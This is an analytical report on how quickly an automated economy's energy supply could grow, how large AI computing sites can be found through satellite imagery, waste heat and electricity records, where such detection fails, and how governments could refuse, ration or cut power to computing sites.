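At one joule per second, the system generates that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or about ten days. Nearly two-thirds of the energy investment is for moving the electricity. An owner who used the power only by day, where the panels stood, could cut the ten days to 1.7. The fastest-growing design therefore has no long power lines, which makes such projects harder to restrain.

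Ten days is too optimistic as a guide to growth, because it leaves out the factories. Normally the energy that goes into a factory hardly matters, since the factory runs for decades. But in an economy that grows at a rate g, the average machine has been working for a time of only 1/g. At 10% a day that is ten days, which is less than the 16 days an aluminium smelting cell needs just to process as much energy as went into building it. For the 1,000-kilometre system with batteries, Binder adds up 36 such processes and gets a payback time, in days, of

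10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. Since g can be at most one divided by the payback time, it must satisfy g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1. That gives about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Counting the time needed to build the factories and to process materials makes it 16 days.

Binder repeats the calculation for systems with and without batteries and long-distance lines, and adds transport delays of up to twelve days at each step in the supply chain. The doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. If he assumes that the 1,000-kilometre system's factories are as heavy and expensive as today's, the doubling time is 32 days without delays. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on implausibly light machinery.

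Binder's estimate assumes that there are already plenty of robots. No one yet makes this kind of perovskite cell on a large scale, and engineers have shown that a key catalyst in the batteries works for hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year. Binder worked out many of the details with the help of an AI model, and he warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. He leaves out atomically precise manufacturing, or building objects atom by atom, which might be faster still.

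Materials would eventually run short too. Known reserves of caesium would be enough for about 60 terawatts of this design and reserves of iodine for about 70, which is three to four times all the energy people use now. Tin would run out at around 500 terawatts and copper at about 1,100. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would be costly, and Binder thinks engineers could design cells without caesium. Caesium could therefore be a useful chokepoint, but probably not for long.

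The larger doubt is whether the rest of the economy could keep up. Binder thinks mining and smelting could, but concedes that robots and chips, which need much longer supply chains, might hold growth back more than energy does. The sixteen-day doubling is best read as a claim that energy supply alone would not prevent growth that fast.

### How much warning would outsiders get?

Suppose a project uses 1 gigawatt, about as much as the largest AI data centres do now, and its owner wants 1 terawatt, roughly twice the average output of all American power stations. That is a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings. The table shows how long this growth would take at three of the doubling times above, and what that means for anyone who wants to stop the project before it reaches 1 terawatt.

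| How the economy gets its energy | Doubling time | From 1 GW to 1 TW | Growth in a year | Size at which outsiders must act, if stopping it takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's solar farms | 17 months | 14 years | 1.6-fold | 790 GW |
| Today's energy mix | 7 months | 6 years | 3.2-fold | 560 GW |
| Short-lived solar film | 16 days | 160 days | Far past 1 TW | 0.37 GW |

In the first two cases, annual inspections would probably be enough. The project would grow by a factor of between one and a half and a little over three between inspections, and governments could debate for six months without losing the chance to act. They would still want to act much earlier than the table requires, because a project of several hundred gigawatts may be able to defend itself.

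In the third case, a project could pass an inspection at 1 gigawatt and reach 1 terawatt well before the next inspection a year later. Outsiders would have to check it every 16 days to see it at least once per doubling, and they would need two measurements to learn that it was growing. If they took six months to respond, they would have to start when the project used about 370 megawatts to finish before it reached 1 terawatt. That is less than many ordinary power stations produce, so the project might not seem alarming. Its solar film would cover about 14 square kilometres, whereas a terawatt would take nearly 38,000, almost the area of Switzerland.

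Outsiders could wait for evidence that a project was dangerous with the slower technologies, but with the fastest they would need to agree on a response in advance, and perhaps authorize someone to carry it out without further discussion.

The move from the first row to the third would be gradual. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them, and they estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubles after every three, a middle value, and the initial doubling time is one year, then the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. The tenth takes about six weeks. Ten doublings would take ten years at a constant growth rate, but here they take 5.4 years, more than half of which is spent on the first three. An inspection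 schedule that suited the early years would be far too slow by the end, so any agreement should tie the frequency of inspections to the growth that inspectors measure.

### The waste-heat limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. If people add heat, the planet warms until it radiates enough to balance the extra. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman considers this the hardest of the Earth's physical limits to engineer around.

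The limit depends on the Earth's surface area, which is about 510 million square kilometres, or 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Adding one watt per square metre therefore takes 510 terawatts. The 18 terawatts that people use today are only 0.035 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases and other human influences on the climate now have a net warming effect of around 3 watts per square metre. One more watt per square metre would eventually warm the world by something like 0.8°C.

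That leaves a lot of room by present standards, but exponential growth could use it up quickly. A project that had reached 1 terawatt would need nine more doublings to reach 510 terawatts. These would take 13 years, a little over five years, or less than five months at the three speeds in the table.

How much heat a power source adds depends on where its energy comes from. Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it is new heat, including the plant's waste heat. A typical fission plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so 510 terawatts of heat would yield only about 170 terawatts of electricity. Fusion plants that make electricity from steam would have similar losses. Burning fossil fuels also adds heat, although the carbon dioxide does far more harm.

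Solar panels mostly redirect energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. Sunlight that would have warmed the ground becomes electricity, and then heat wherever someone uses it. The total heat absorbed hardly changes if the panels cover something dark, such as the ocean, but it rises if they cover bright ground. Suppose the average sunlight is 200 watts per square metre, desert sand reflects 35% of it and a panel reflects 10%. The panel then makes the Earth absorb an extra 50 watts per square metre, more than the 40 watts of electricity that Binder's film would produce. A very large solar industry would have to choose dark sites or make other surfaces more reflective to compensate.

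Shulman imagines a civilisation that harvests 5 to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The lower figure is about 10,000 terawatts, or around a million watts per person. Collecting that much over dark surfaces might change the planet's heat balance fairly little, but releasing the same amount from fusion would add about 20 watts per square metre, several times the warming effect of everything people have done to the climate so far.

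A country could physically exceed the limit. If it built 500 terawatts of fusion, it would get all of the power but share the warming with the rest of the world. Other countries would then have a reason to object that is unrelated to AI or the long reflection, and they could quantify it. The warming would also give the owner a reason to move its industry and computing off the planet, which Shulman expects an economy to start doing as it approached the limit.

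## Can a large project be found by its power use and heat?

A project's waste heat can help outsiders find it long before the heat could affect the climate. A computing site's cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Sites that draw hundreds of megawatts are hard to miss if nobody is trying to hide them. Sites that draw around 10 megawatts start to look like ordinary commercial buildings, and those that draw 100 kilowatts have almost no distinctive features.

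*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), an early proposal to look for undeclared data centres with infrared images and energy monitoring, sets two standards for such methods. They should give warning before a violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and they should be very likely to reveal a violation. The first standard is fairly easy to meet for big sites because they take so long to build, but the second is harder.

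### What a computing site looks like from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation finds and measures the large AI data centres on its public list. Three features together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or a factory. The cooling equipment appears as rows of rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a line along the walls. The third feature is a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of grid electricity. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, but in China it is often inside a building. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a hall of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

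Most of Epoch AI's discoveries begin with a tip from a news story, a company announcement, a commercial database or a social media post. For example, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Sometimes they find one site while looking for another, as when a search for a Meta data centre in Ohio also turned up new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Many of the details come from permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American owners normally need permission to install them. The application may list the number and size of the generators, and sometimes includes blueprints.

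The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about searching without a tip. In its report, it concludes that an analyst who didn't already know the location might fail to identify even a very large data centre, because the halls can look generic. It considers satellite photographs much more useful for following construction at known sites, and gives two examples. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre at Ajman were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations. The steelwork still looked incomplete in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, although the company had permission for only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

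The Memphis case gives some hope that visibility leads to restraint, but the outcome there depended on local residents who objected, a permit that set a numerical limit, and a public authority that could enforce it. A foreign government with the same photograph would have had none of these.

### From cooling units to megawatts

Once Epoch AI has found a site, it estimates how much computing hardware the cooling equipment could serve:

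IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The researchers used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out the cooling capacity of each type of unit from its number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. They allow for overhead because the equipment also has to remove heat from lights and power supplies. Unless they have better information, they calculate the whole facility's power by multiplying the IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else.

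One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from those measurements. A permit for the building lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion, so the estimate is less than 1% off. The IT power has to be somewhat lower, because the towers cool more than the computers. With the usual factor of 1.2 for Google, it would be between about 175 and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts the IT power of the whole site at 237 megawatts.

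Omaha is one of only two cases in which Epoch AI could check its model against a known cooling capacity, and both estimates were almost exactly right. The model's other estimates were between 77% and 118% of the figures available for comparison, such as estimates from the number of chips. These comparisons slightly overstate the model's accuracy because the researchers had tuned it with the same data. Specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be as much as double or half the estimate, depending on how the owner runs it. The error is usually no more than a factor of 1.4, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would have between 71 and 140. That is too imprecise to enforce a limit of exactly 100 megawatts, but precise enough to distinguish a 100-megawatt site from a 10-megawatt one.

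The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated that a single building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin had a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard building poses a different problem because it can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

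Several kinds of evidence together are much better than one. For OpenAI's site at Abilene, Epoch AI had six separate estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. But these are all estimates of capacity. The fans look much the same from above whether the hall is full of working chips or half empty, so counting them shows roughly how much power a site could use, but little about how much it is using today.

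### How much of the world's computing do outsiders see?

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

The other half may be missing because of what Epoch AI chooses to cover, rather than because it is hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mainly in the United States, and with some exceptions leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that there are many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing capacity. A government with its own satellites and the power to demand documents should do considerably better. Still, an inspector can't be sure that no forbidden project exists without accounting for what the list leaves out, which is about half of the total.

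Sales records help limit how large a hidden site could be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an Existential Risk Observatory paper about enforcing AI agreements, uses Epoch AI data in which researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, the largest possible hidden site would need about a gigawatt. This is a very loose limit, since a site that large would rival the biggest data centres in operation. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is.

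### Where detection breaks down

For smaller sites, Koopmanschap and Barten rely heavily on an experiment by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts).

Four sites are far too few to establish the power level at which recognition fails. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the figure of 10 depends partly on which sites happened to be included. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it covers. If the program had found 30 out of 30, for example, it could still miss as many as one in ten in the long run.

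Searching a whole country is harder than recognising a data centre in a sample, because of false alarms. Suppose there are 100,000 buildings of about the right size and a program wrongly flags 1% of them. Analysts would have to check 1,000 other buildings to find perhaps a handful of real sites. An intelligence agency could manage that, but the number of false alarms grows quickly as the sites get smaller, because there are many more small buildings than big ones.

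Koopmanschap and Barten give a physical reason to expect a change at around 10 megawatts, which makes their conclusion more convincing than Clymer's sample alone would. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt computing site fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In 2018 only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers is suspicious. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital. A 100-kilowatt site fits into a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

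| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Other places with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | Aluminium smelters, large bitcoin mines |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Paper mills, chip factories, hospital campuses |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
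| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial customers in the United States |

Electricity use has the same problem. Data centres, smelters, chemical plants and cold stores all have high demand around the clock, whereas most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. In 2023, researchers estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which was probably too low. An electricity company would notice a customer that draws 10 megawatts, but as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, it couldn't tell from the size of the load that the customer was running AI.

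Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if nobody is hiding, outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that their chances fall sharply below that. Deliberate concealment lowers the chances at every size. They say it would then be impossible to rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single piece of public research, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that concealment is under-investigated. They don't discuss what anyone would do after finding a violation.

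Some proposed agreements would require far more than this. One draft treaty from 2025 that Koopmanschap and Barten examine would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which use about as much power as a dozen American homes. Satellites could not enforce a threshold that low, and even a higher one would lose its value as the power needed for a given task fell.

### What thermal images and electricity records add

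A thermal image can show whether the cooling equipment visible in an ordinary photograph is hot. SatVu, which sells such images, launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. The satellite can distinguish objects about 3.5 metres across, which is enough to tell a block of chillers from the building beside it. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says the company can detect a data centre starting up days or weeks before any public announcement, and can tell which parts of a campus are running. The document is advertising to investors, and its main example is a single bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. But the claim is plausible, and it addresses the biggest weakness of counting fans.

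Converting a thermal image into megawatts is much harder. A thermal satellite measures how warm surfaces are, but a data centre gets rid of most of its heat through warm air or water vapour, and the sun also heats roofs. Masley argues that the satellite readings in a study of the land around data centres may show only that buildings are hotter than the ground they replaced. Comparing images of the same site on different nights would avoid some of these problems.

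Electricity records are far more exact. A meter measures the energy a customer used, hour by hour, and the electricity company already needs the readings for billing. The records cover only grid power, however, and some of the largest AI sites have started up on their own gas turbines because a grid connection takes too long.

The methods also differ in how much cooperation they need from the country being watched. Satellites need a clear sky but no permission. Aircraft can see more, but a government can keep them out of its airspace. Ground sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are no use for a search. Electricity records require the cooperation of the electricity company, and usually of its government. A state can therefore inspect its own companies' bills fairly easily, but a rival would need a treaty to see them and would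 have to trust that they were genuine.

Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellite images have an 80% chance of exposing a site and electricity records have a 60% chance. If the two chances are independent, both methods would miss the site only 8% of the time. They might not be independent if the owner is hiding the site, since an owner who tries to defeat one method would probably think about the other.

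*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to six other kinds of check. Three use equipment at the site: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. A large project employs many people, and any of them could reveal it, whatever its buildings look like.

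### Spreading one computation over many sites

Computers in different places can work on the same training run, so a search for the largest sites may not find the largest projects. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would connect the sites.

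Every site would have its own copy of the model. For each batch of training data, each site would process a share and calculate how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change. The sites would then combine their results and update all the copies in the same way before the next batch. This means sending an amount of data as large as the model across the network for every batch, and the plan is practical only if the chips don't spend too long waiting for that data.

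Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters that would learn from 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 100 days. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run would take about 1.8 million batches of 4.8 seconds each. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre. If each link could carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable, sending the data would take about another 200 milliseconds. Exchanging data after each batch would therefore lengthen the run by at most 5%, or five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

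None of this would make the project hard to see. The smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts, 30 times the 10-megawatt size at which Clymer's program found everything. To keep every site below 10 megawatts, the owner of a 10-gigawatt run would need more than a thousand sites and new fibre between them, which requires permits and construction crews. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus unless they can't get enough power in one place, because long-distance links can fail and complicate the engineering.

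Spreading a project across many sites hides a medium-sized project much better than a large one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a run on 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 120 megawatts in a single building. Divided among 20 sites, it would draw only about 6 megawatts at each, the same as 5,500 American homes. They think power use wouldn't be much help in finding sites that small, and they expect that a government determined to break an agreement would accept a cost increase of 30%. Six megawatts is in the range that Clymer's sample didn't cover, so there is no direct evidence either way.

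More sites also give outsiders more chances to find the project. If they had a 10% chance of finding each of 20 sites, and the chances were independent, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. The real chance is probably lower, because sites built to the same design might all escape notice for the same reason. Finding one site could lead investigators to the others, but it would not by itself stop the computation, which could continue at the remaining 19 sites at nearly the same speed.

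Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking chips from the factories, of which there are fewer than 20, and treat the search for data centres as a supplement. Their case is strong while so few factories make the chips, but it is weaker for chips that have already left the factory. Power and heat would be most useful for finding those chips.

### Steelworks and smelters

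An industrial build-up involves mines, furnaces and power plants, some of which are hot enough that satellites have tracked them for years. The Gary Works steel plant in Indiana was running four blast furnaces at the beginning of 2020. It had wound down three of them by early May because of the pandemic, and Climate TRACE, a group that estimates greenhouse gas emissions, could see the plant's heat signature fade in infrared images from public satellites. Enlit reported that the research group TransitionZero used the same kind of image to estimate the production of each of 345 steel plants from the intensity of its hotspots.

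Satellite heat monitoring works even in a war, without cooperation on the ground. *Conflict monitoring with VIIRS Nightfire* used satellite heat detections to follow heavy industry in Ukraine after the Russian invasion of 2022. In the areas Ukraine held, industrial heat fell sharply. In the areas Russia had occupied before 2022, it stayed at its pre-war level, although many of the plants were less than 30 kilometres from the front. Plants that the two armies fought over went completely cold.

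All the steel examples, however, involve blast furnaces, which burn coal and produce almost three-quarters of the world's steel. The evidence for electric plants is much weaker. According to Trellis, Climate TRACE instead uses government data about electricity grids to estimate emissions from electric arc furnaces and aluminium plants. This suggests that a smelter's heat is a poor guide to how much metal it makes, though satellites may still be able to detect the heat. That could become a serious gap, because an automated economy that had outgrown fossil fuels would run its furnaces on electricity. Outsiders would then have to look for the buildings and for the solar farms or other power plants that supplied them. The biggest smelters would remain conspicuous for a while, since the one in Bahrain draws 1.6 gigawatts, more than any AI data centre in operation.

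Heat readings could also go out of date too quickly if the economy grew very fast. *Annual dynamics of global remote industrial heat sources dataset* maps cement plants, refineries and other hot industrial sites around the world for each year from 2012 to 2021. The Ukrainian analysis averaged its readings over 30 days to smooth out noise. Yearly maps would be good enough to follow an economy that doubled every 17 months. If it doubled every 16 days, the economy would have grown much larger by the time anyone read even a 30-day average. Satellites already take pictures often enough to provide more frequent readings, but these would be noisier and cause more false alarms.

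### What power cannot reveal

Even a perfect measurement of a site's power use would not show what the site is for. The bitcoin mine at Rockdale has substations and cooling systems much like those of an AI data centre. When a site is known to do AI work, Epoch AI still often can't tell who is using the chips, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from Oracle and Amazon under frequently secret arrangements.

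An electricity company with frequent readings of a site's power use might be able to guess whether the site was training a model, because training tends to draw power fairly predictably, whereas answering users' requests and running research experiments cause larger swings. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a government trying to deceive inspectors. They think it might become feasible if inspectors could temporarily see the code and learn how known tasks affect the readings.

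Power measurements are more useful when inspectors have access to the site and can check them against what the owner has declared. Baker and colleagues describe a form of accounting in which the owner reports every computation, inspectors repeat a sample of them on trusted machines, and sensors show whether the reported work accounts for everything the chips could have done. Suppose a 100-megawatt site used 800 gigawatt-hours in a year and the reported work explained only 700. The missing 100 gigawatt-hours could run an 11-megawatt site all year, so a small discrepancy at a known data centre could matter as much as a hidden data centre. Engineers have yet to build or test much of the equipment this would require, and the owner would have to let the inspectors in.

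Such accounts could show that a training run took place and how much computing it used. They would show very little about what the model could do, because a model that designs vaccines might take as much electricity to train as one that designs pathogens.

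## Can governments cut off or ration the power of a computing site?

An electricity company can't tell from its meter what a customer is computing, but it can usually disconnect the customer. Governments and grid operators already refuse or delay connections for large sites, attach conditions to their supply and cut their power in emergencies. They do this for reasons of reliability, cost, climate policy or local concern, not AI safety. These measures work mainly on sites that depend on the grid, and many owners now plan to generate their own electricity.

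### Getting a connection

The developer of a large site normally has to request grid power long before the site opens. Refusing the request at that stage does the least harm, because nobody relies on the site yet.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) covers any site whose new or enlarged connection would take its demand above 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's utility commission may lower. The applicant must show that it has rights to the land, pay at least $100,000 for a first study, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead it to withdraw this one. These rules are meant to discourage speculators, who are common. According to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026), the queue at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was more than five times its record peak demand of 85.5 gigawatts. That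 is over 427 gigawatts, or about fourteen times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, and much of it will never exist.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, now studies large power users' requests to connect to the grid in batches. It expects to finish the transmission plan for the first batch in autumn 2027, more than a year after Texas approved the process, and the lines must still be built after that. A government that wanted more time could get some by not speeding up the queue, though nobody designed this delay to slow AI down.

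Singapore rations capacity more openly. After a years-long moratorium, its government began inviting companies to compete for a fixed amount of new data-centre capacity. In August 2026, EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026) announced that four operators had provisionally been awarded 200 megawatts. Together with the 80 megawatts awarded in the previous round, this is roughly a quarter of the IT power at Amazon's New Carlisle site. The government chose projects partly for their energy efficiency and use of green power, but also, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, because they would improve Singapore's computing capabilities for AI. A safety authority could run a similar competition with different criteria.

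In Ireland, data centres grew from 5% of national electricity demand in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to the country's energy regulator, the CRU. From 2021, grid operators could offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The law firm William Fry describes the effect as a de facto moratorium, although the regulator had said a moratorium was not appropriate. A new policy replaced those rules in December 2025, and operators now assess each application and end those the local network can't accommodate. They must give objective reasons because European Union law limits the grounds for refusing a connection, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) points out. Concern about what an applicant's AI might do would probably not be enough without new legislation.

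The American federal government has limited control over electricity supply. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states, while the states control retail sales and decide where power plants may go. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for large customers. The orders changed no rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. FERC also expressly declined to claim new authority over these customers' connections to the grid, according to White & Case.

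FERC has also stopped a grid operator from taking more control. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states, wanted to curtail large customers that didn't bring matching new generation. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of the plan because the curtailment intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC also denied a complaint in which PJM's independent market monitor sought to establish that PJM could reject large loads, according to RTO Insider. In November, PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large customers together in one year-long review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). All these disputes are about how to connect data centres quickly without blackouts or unfair bills. An agency that wanted to withhold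 power for safety reasons would need a different mandate, and in the United States it would probably also need the states' cooperation.

Many American counties and towns have also paused new data centres, usually because residents object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills. These moratoria can stop a particular building, but its owner may build it elsewhere, and they don't affect existing sites. If chips keep improving at the present rate, a site that can't get a larger power connection could still do about 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before by replacing its old chips.

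### Conditions and power cuts

To reduce the power of a running site, an authority needs both the equipment and a legal reason to do so. Texas law requires local utilities to have a procedure for curtailing most large customers that connect to the transmission grid after 2025. The procedure applies when power is so short that the grid operator, ERCOT, must cut off ordinary customers, and the utility must install any equipment it needs before the large customer connects. Grid operators can almost certainly cut very large loads. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, ERCOT had utilities shed more than 10 gigawatts, as much as ten one-gigawatt data centres would use.

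The legal grounds for interrupting a site's power are much narrower. Texas also lets ERCOT order large sites with substantial backup generation to start their generators or reduce their demand, but only after it has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market. If electricity is plentiful, the law gives ERCOT no grounds to interrupt a site, however dangerous its computation might be. The site may choose between the two responses, and although both relieve the grid, a site that starts its generators can carry on computing.

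Québec has stronger powers over cryptocurrency mining and similar uses of computing. Hydro-Québec, the province's public electricity company, has a special tariff for customers that devote at least 50 kilowatts to these uses. According to its *Québec’s blockchain industry*, the company can cut such a customer to 5% of its highest demand in the previous twelve months, on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. New projects of 5 megawatts or more need a minister's authorisation to connect. In January 2023, the province's energy board also let Hydro-Québec suspend further allocations of power to the industry.

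Hydro-Québec's tariff is a useful precedent because it depends on what the customer's computers are doing. The utility relies on customers to declare this use, and can charge a customer for connection costs if it discovers within five years that the customer was mining cryptocurrency under another description. An AI tariff could work the same way, although an inspector would find it much harder to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one than to recognise a mining machine.

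The Québec cuts, however, are a weak way to ration computation. Three hundred hours is 3.4% of a year, so a site that normally ran at full power would lose about 3.3% of its annual electricity. To halve the site's computing, a government would need permission to impose the same cut for more than 4,600 hours a year.

Smaller reductions need not interrupt anyone's service. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which software cut the power use of an Oracle data centre by 25% for three hours. It slowed or paused less urgent jobs and sent some users' requests to data centres in other regions. The trial suggests that an operator can obey a partial cut without much harm. But some of the computing only moved elsewhere, so to restrain a company, an authority would have to limit all its sites together.

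### Sites that make their own power

Nearly every large data centre can run for a while without the grid. Batteries take over within a fraction of a second and usually last for minutes, long enough to start diesel generators, which can run for as long as they have fuel. At about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site would burn 600,000 litres a day, or around twenty road tankers. Sites commonly store enough fuel for a day or two, so disconnecting one from the grid wouldn't stop its computers immediately. An authority that also blocked fuel deliveries could probably stop them within a week.

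Sites that generate their own power all year are harder to control. Many owners choose this because they can't wait for a grid connection. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* quotes FERC's finding that delays in PJM had led large customers to prefer sites beside power plants. Early in 2026, the market-research company Cleanview counted 46 American data centres that planned to build their own power plants, with a combined capacity of about 56 gigawatts, or roughly 30% of all planned data-centre capacity in the country. Many of these plans will fail, as will many requests in the Texas queue, and some owners want their own plant only until they can connect to the grid. Still, a policy that relied on the grid alone could miss a large share of the biggest new sites.

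In December 2025, FERC found PJM's rules for behind-the-meter generation inadequate, partly because planners didn't fully account for the customers that used it (Sidley, *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*, 2026). FERC told PJM to offer customers beside power plants new kinds of service, including one that doesn't require PJM to serve them when the grid has no spare capacity. In Texas, a large new customer that wants to share a site with an existing power plant generally needs the utility commission's approval. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, refuse it or impose conditions, such as using less power during certain events. If the commission misses the deadline, the arrangement goes ahead, whereas a safety authority would probably want a missed deadline to count as refusal.

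This approval applies only to power plants that were operating and registered with ERCOT by September 2025. If an owner builds a new plant for a new data centre and never connects either to the grid, neither this approval nor the rules for grid connections apply.

Some reliability rules make sites harder to switch off. Ireland requires a new data centre with a maximum demand between 1 and 10 megavolt-amperes (about the same number of megawatts) to have its own generating unit able to meet all of that demand. Sites that comply with the generation rules will be exempt from the mandatory cuts that apply to other large customers in an emergency. For sites above 10 megavolt-amperes, the generator may be nearby rather than on site, and it must have a separate grid connection and meter. This leaves the grid operator with more control. If the generator performs badly, the operator will reduce how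 much power the data centre may draw.

### Gas, turbines and air permits

A site that leaves the grid usually depends on gas instead, and the amount it needs is difficult to hide or stockpile. A plant that turns 40% of the energy in its fuel into electricity needs about 5.7 million cubic metres of gas a day to produce a gigawatt. Delivering that by road would take more than 200 tankers of liquefied gas every day. A 180,000-cubic-metre tank of liquefied gas, the size that large import terminals use, would last about 19 days. The site therefore needs a pipeline, and the pipeline's operator can close the valve on the site's branch without cutting off the nearest town.

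Local law determines whether a gas network operator must cut off a data centre when the government orders it to. Ireland's regulator has introduced no new measures for data centres' gas connections but plans to consult on gas contracts that allow interruptions. It also notes that running a data centre off the grid, mainly on fossil fuel burned at the site, conflicts with national policy. In Texas and other gas-producing regions, a data centre could sit close to the wells and own the connecting pipe, so there would be no independent supplier for the government to order to stop the gas.

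The supply of turbines is another possible chokepoint. Three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and buyers often wait several years for delivery. Governments could ask these companies to report orders from computing sites or to refuse some of them. But owners in a hurry already use smaller turbines, piston engines and fuel cells from other suppliers. Refusing orders would also not affect turbines that are already running until they needed specialised replacement parts, which they do every few years. Controlling turbine supply is therefore more useful for slowing expansion than for stopping a site in an emergency.

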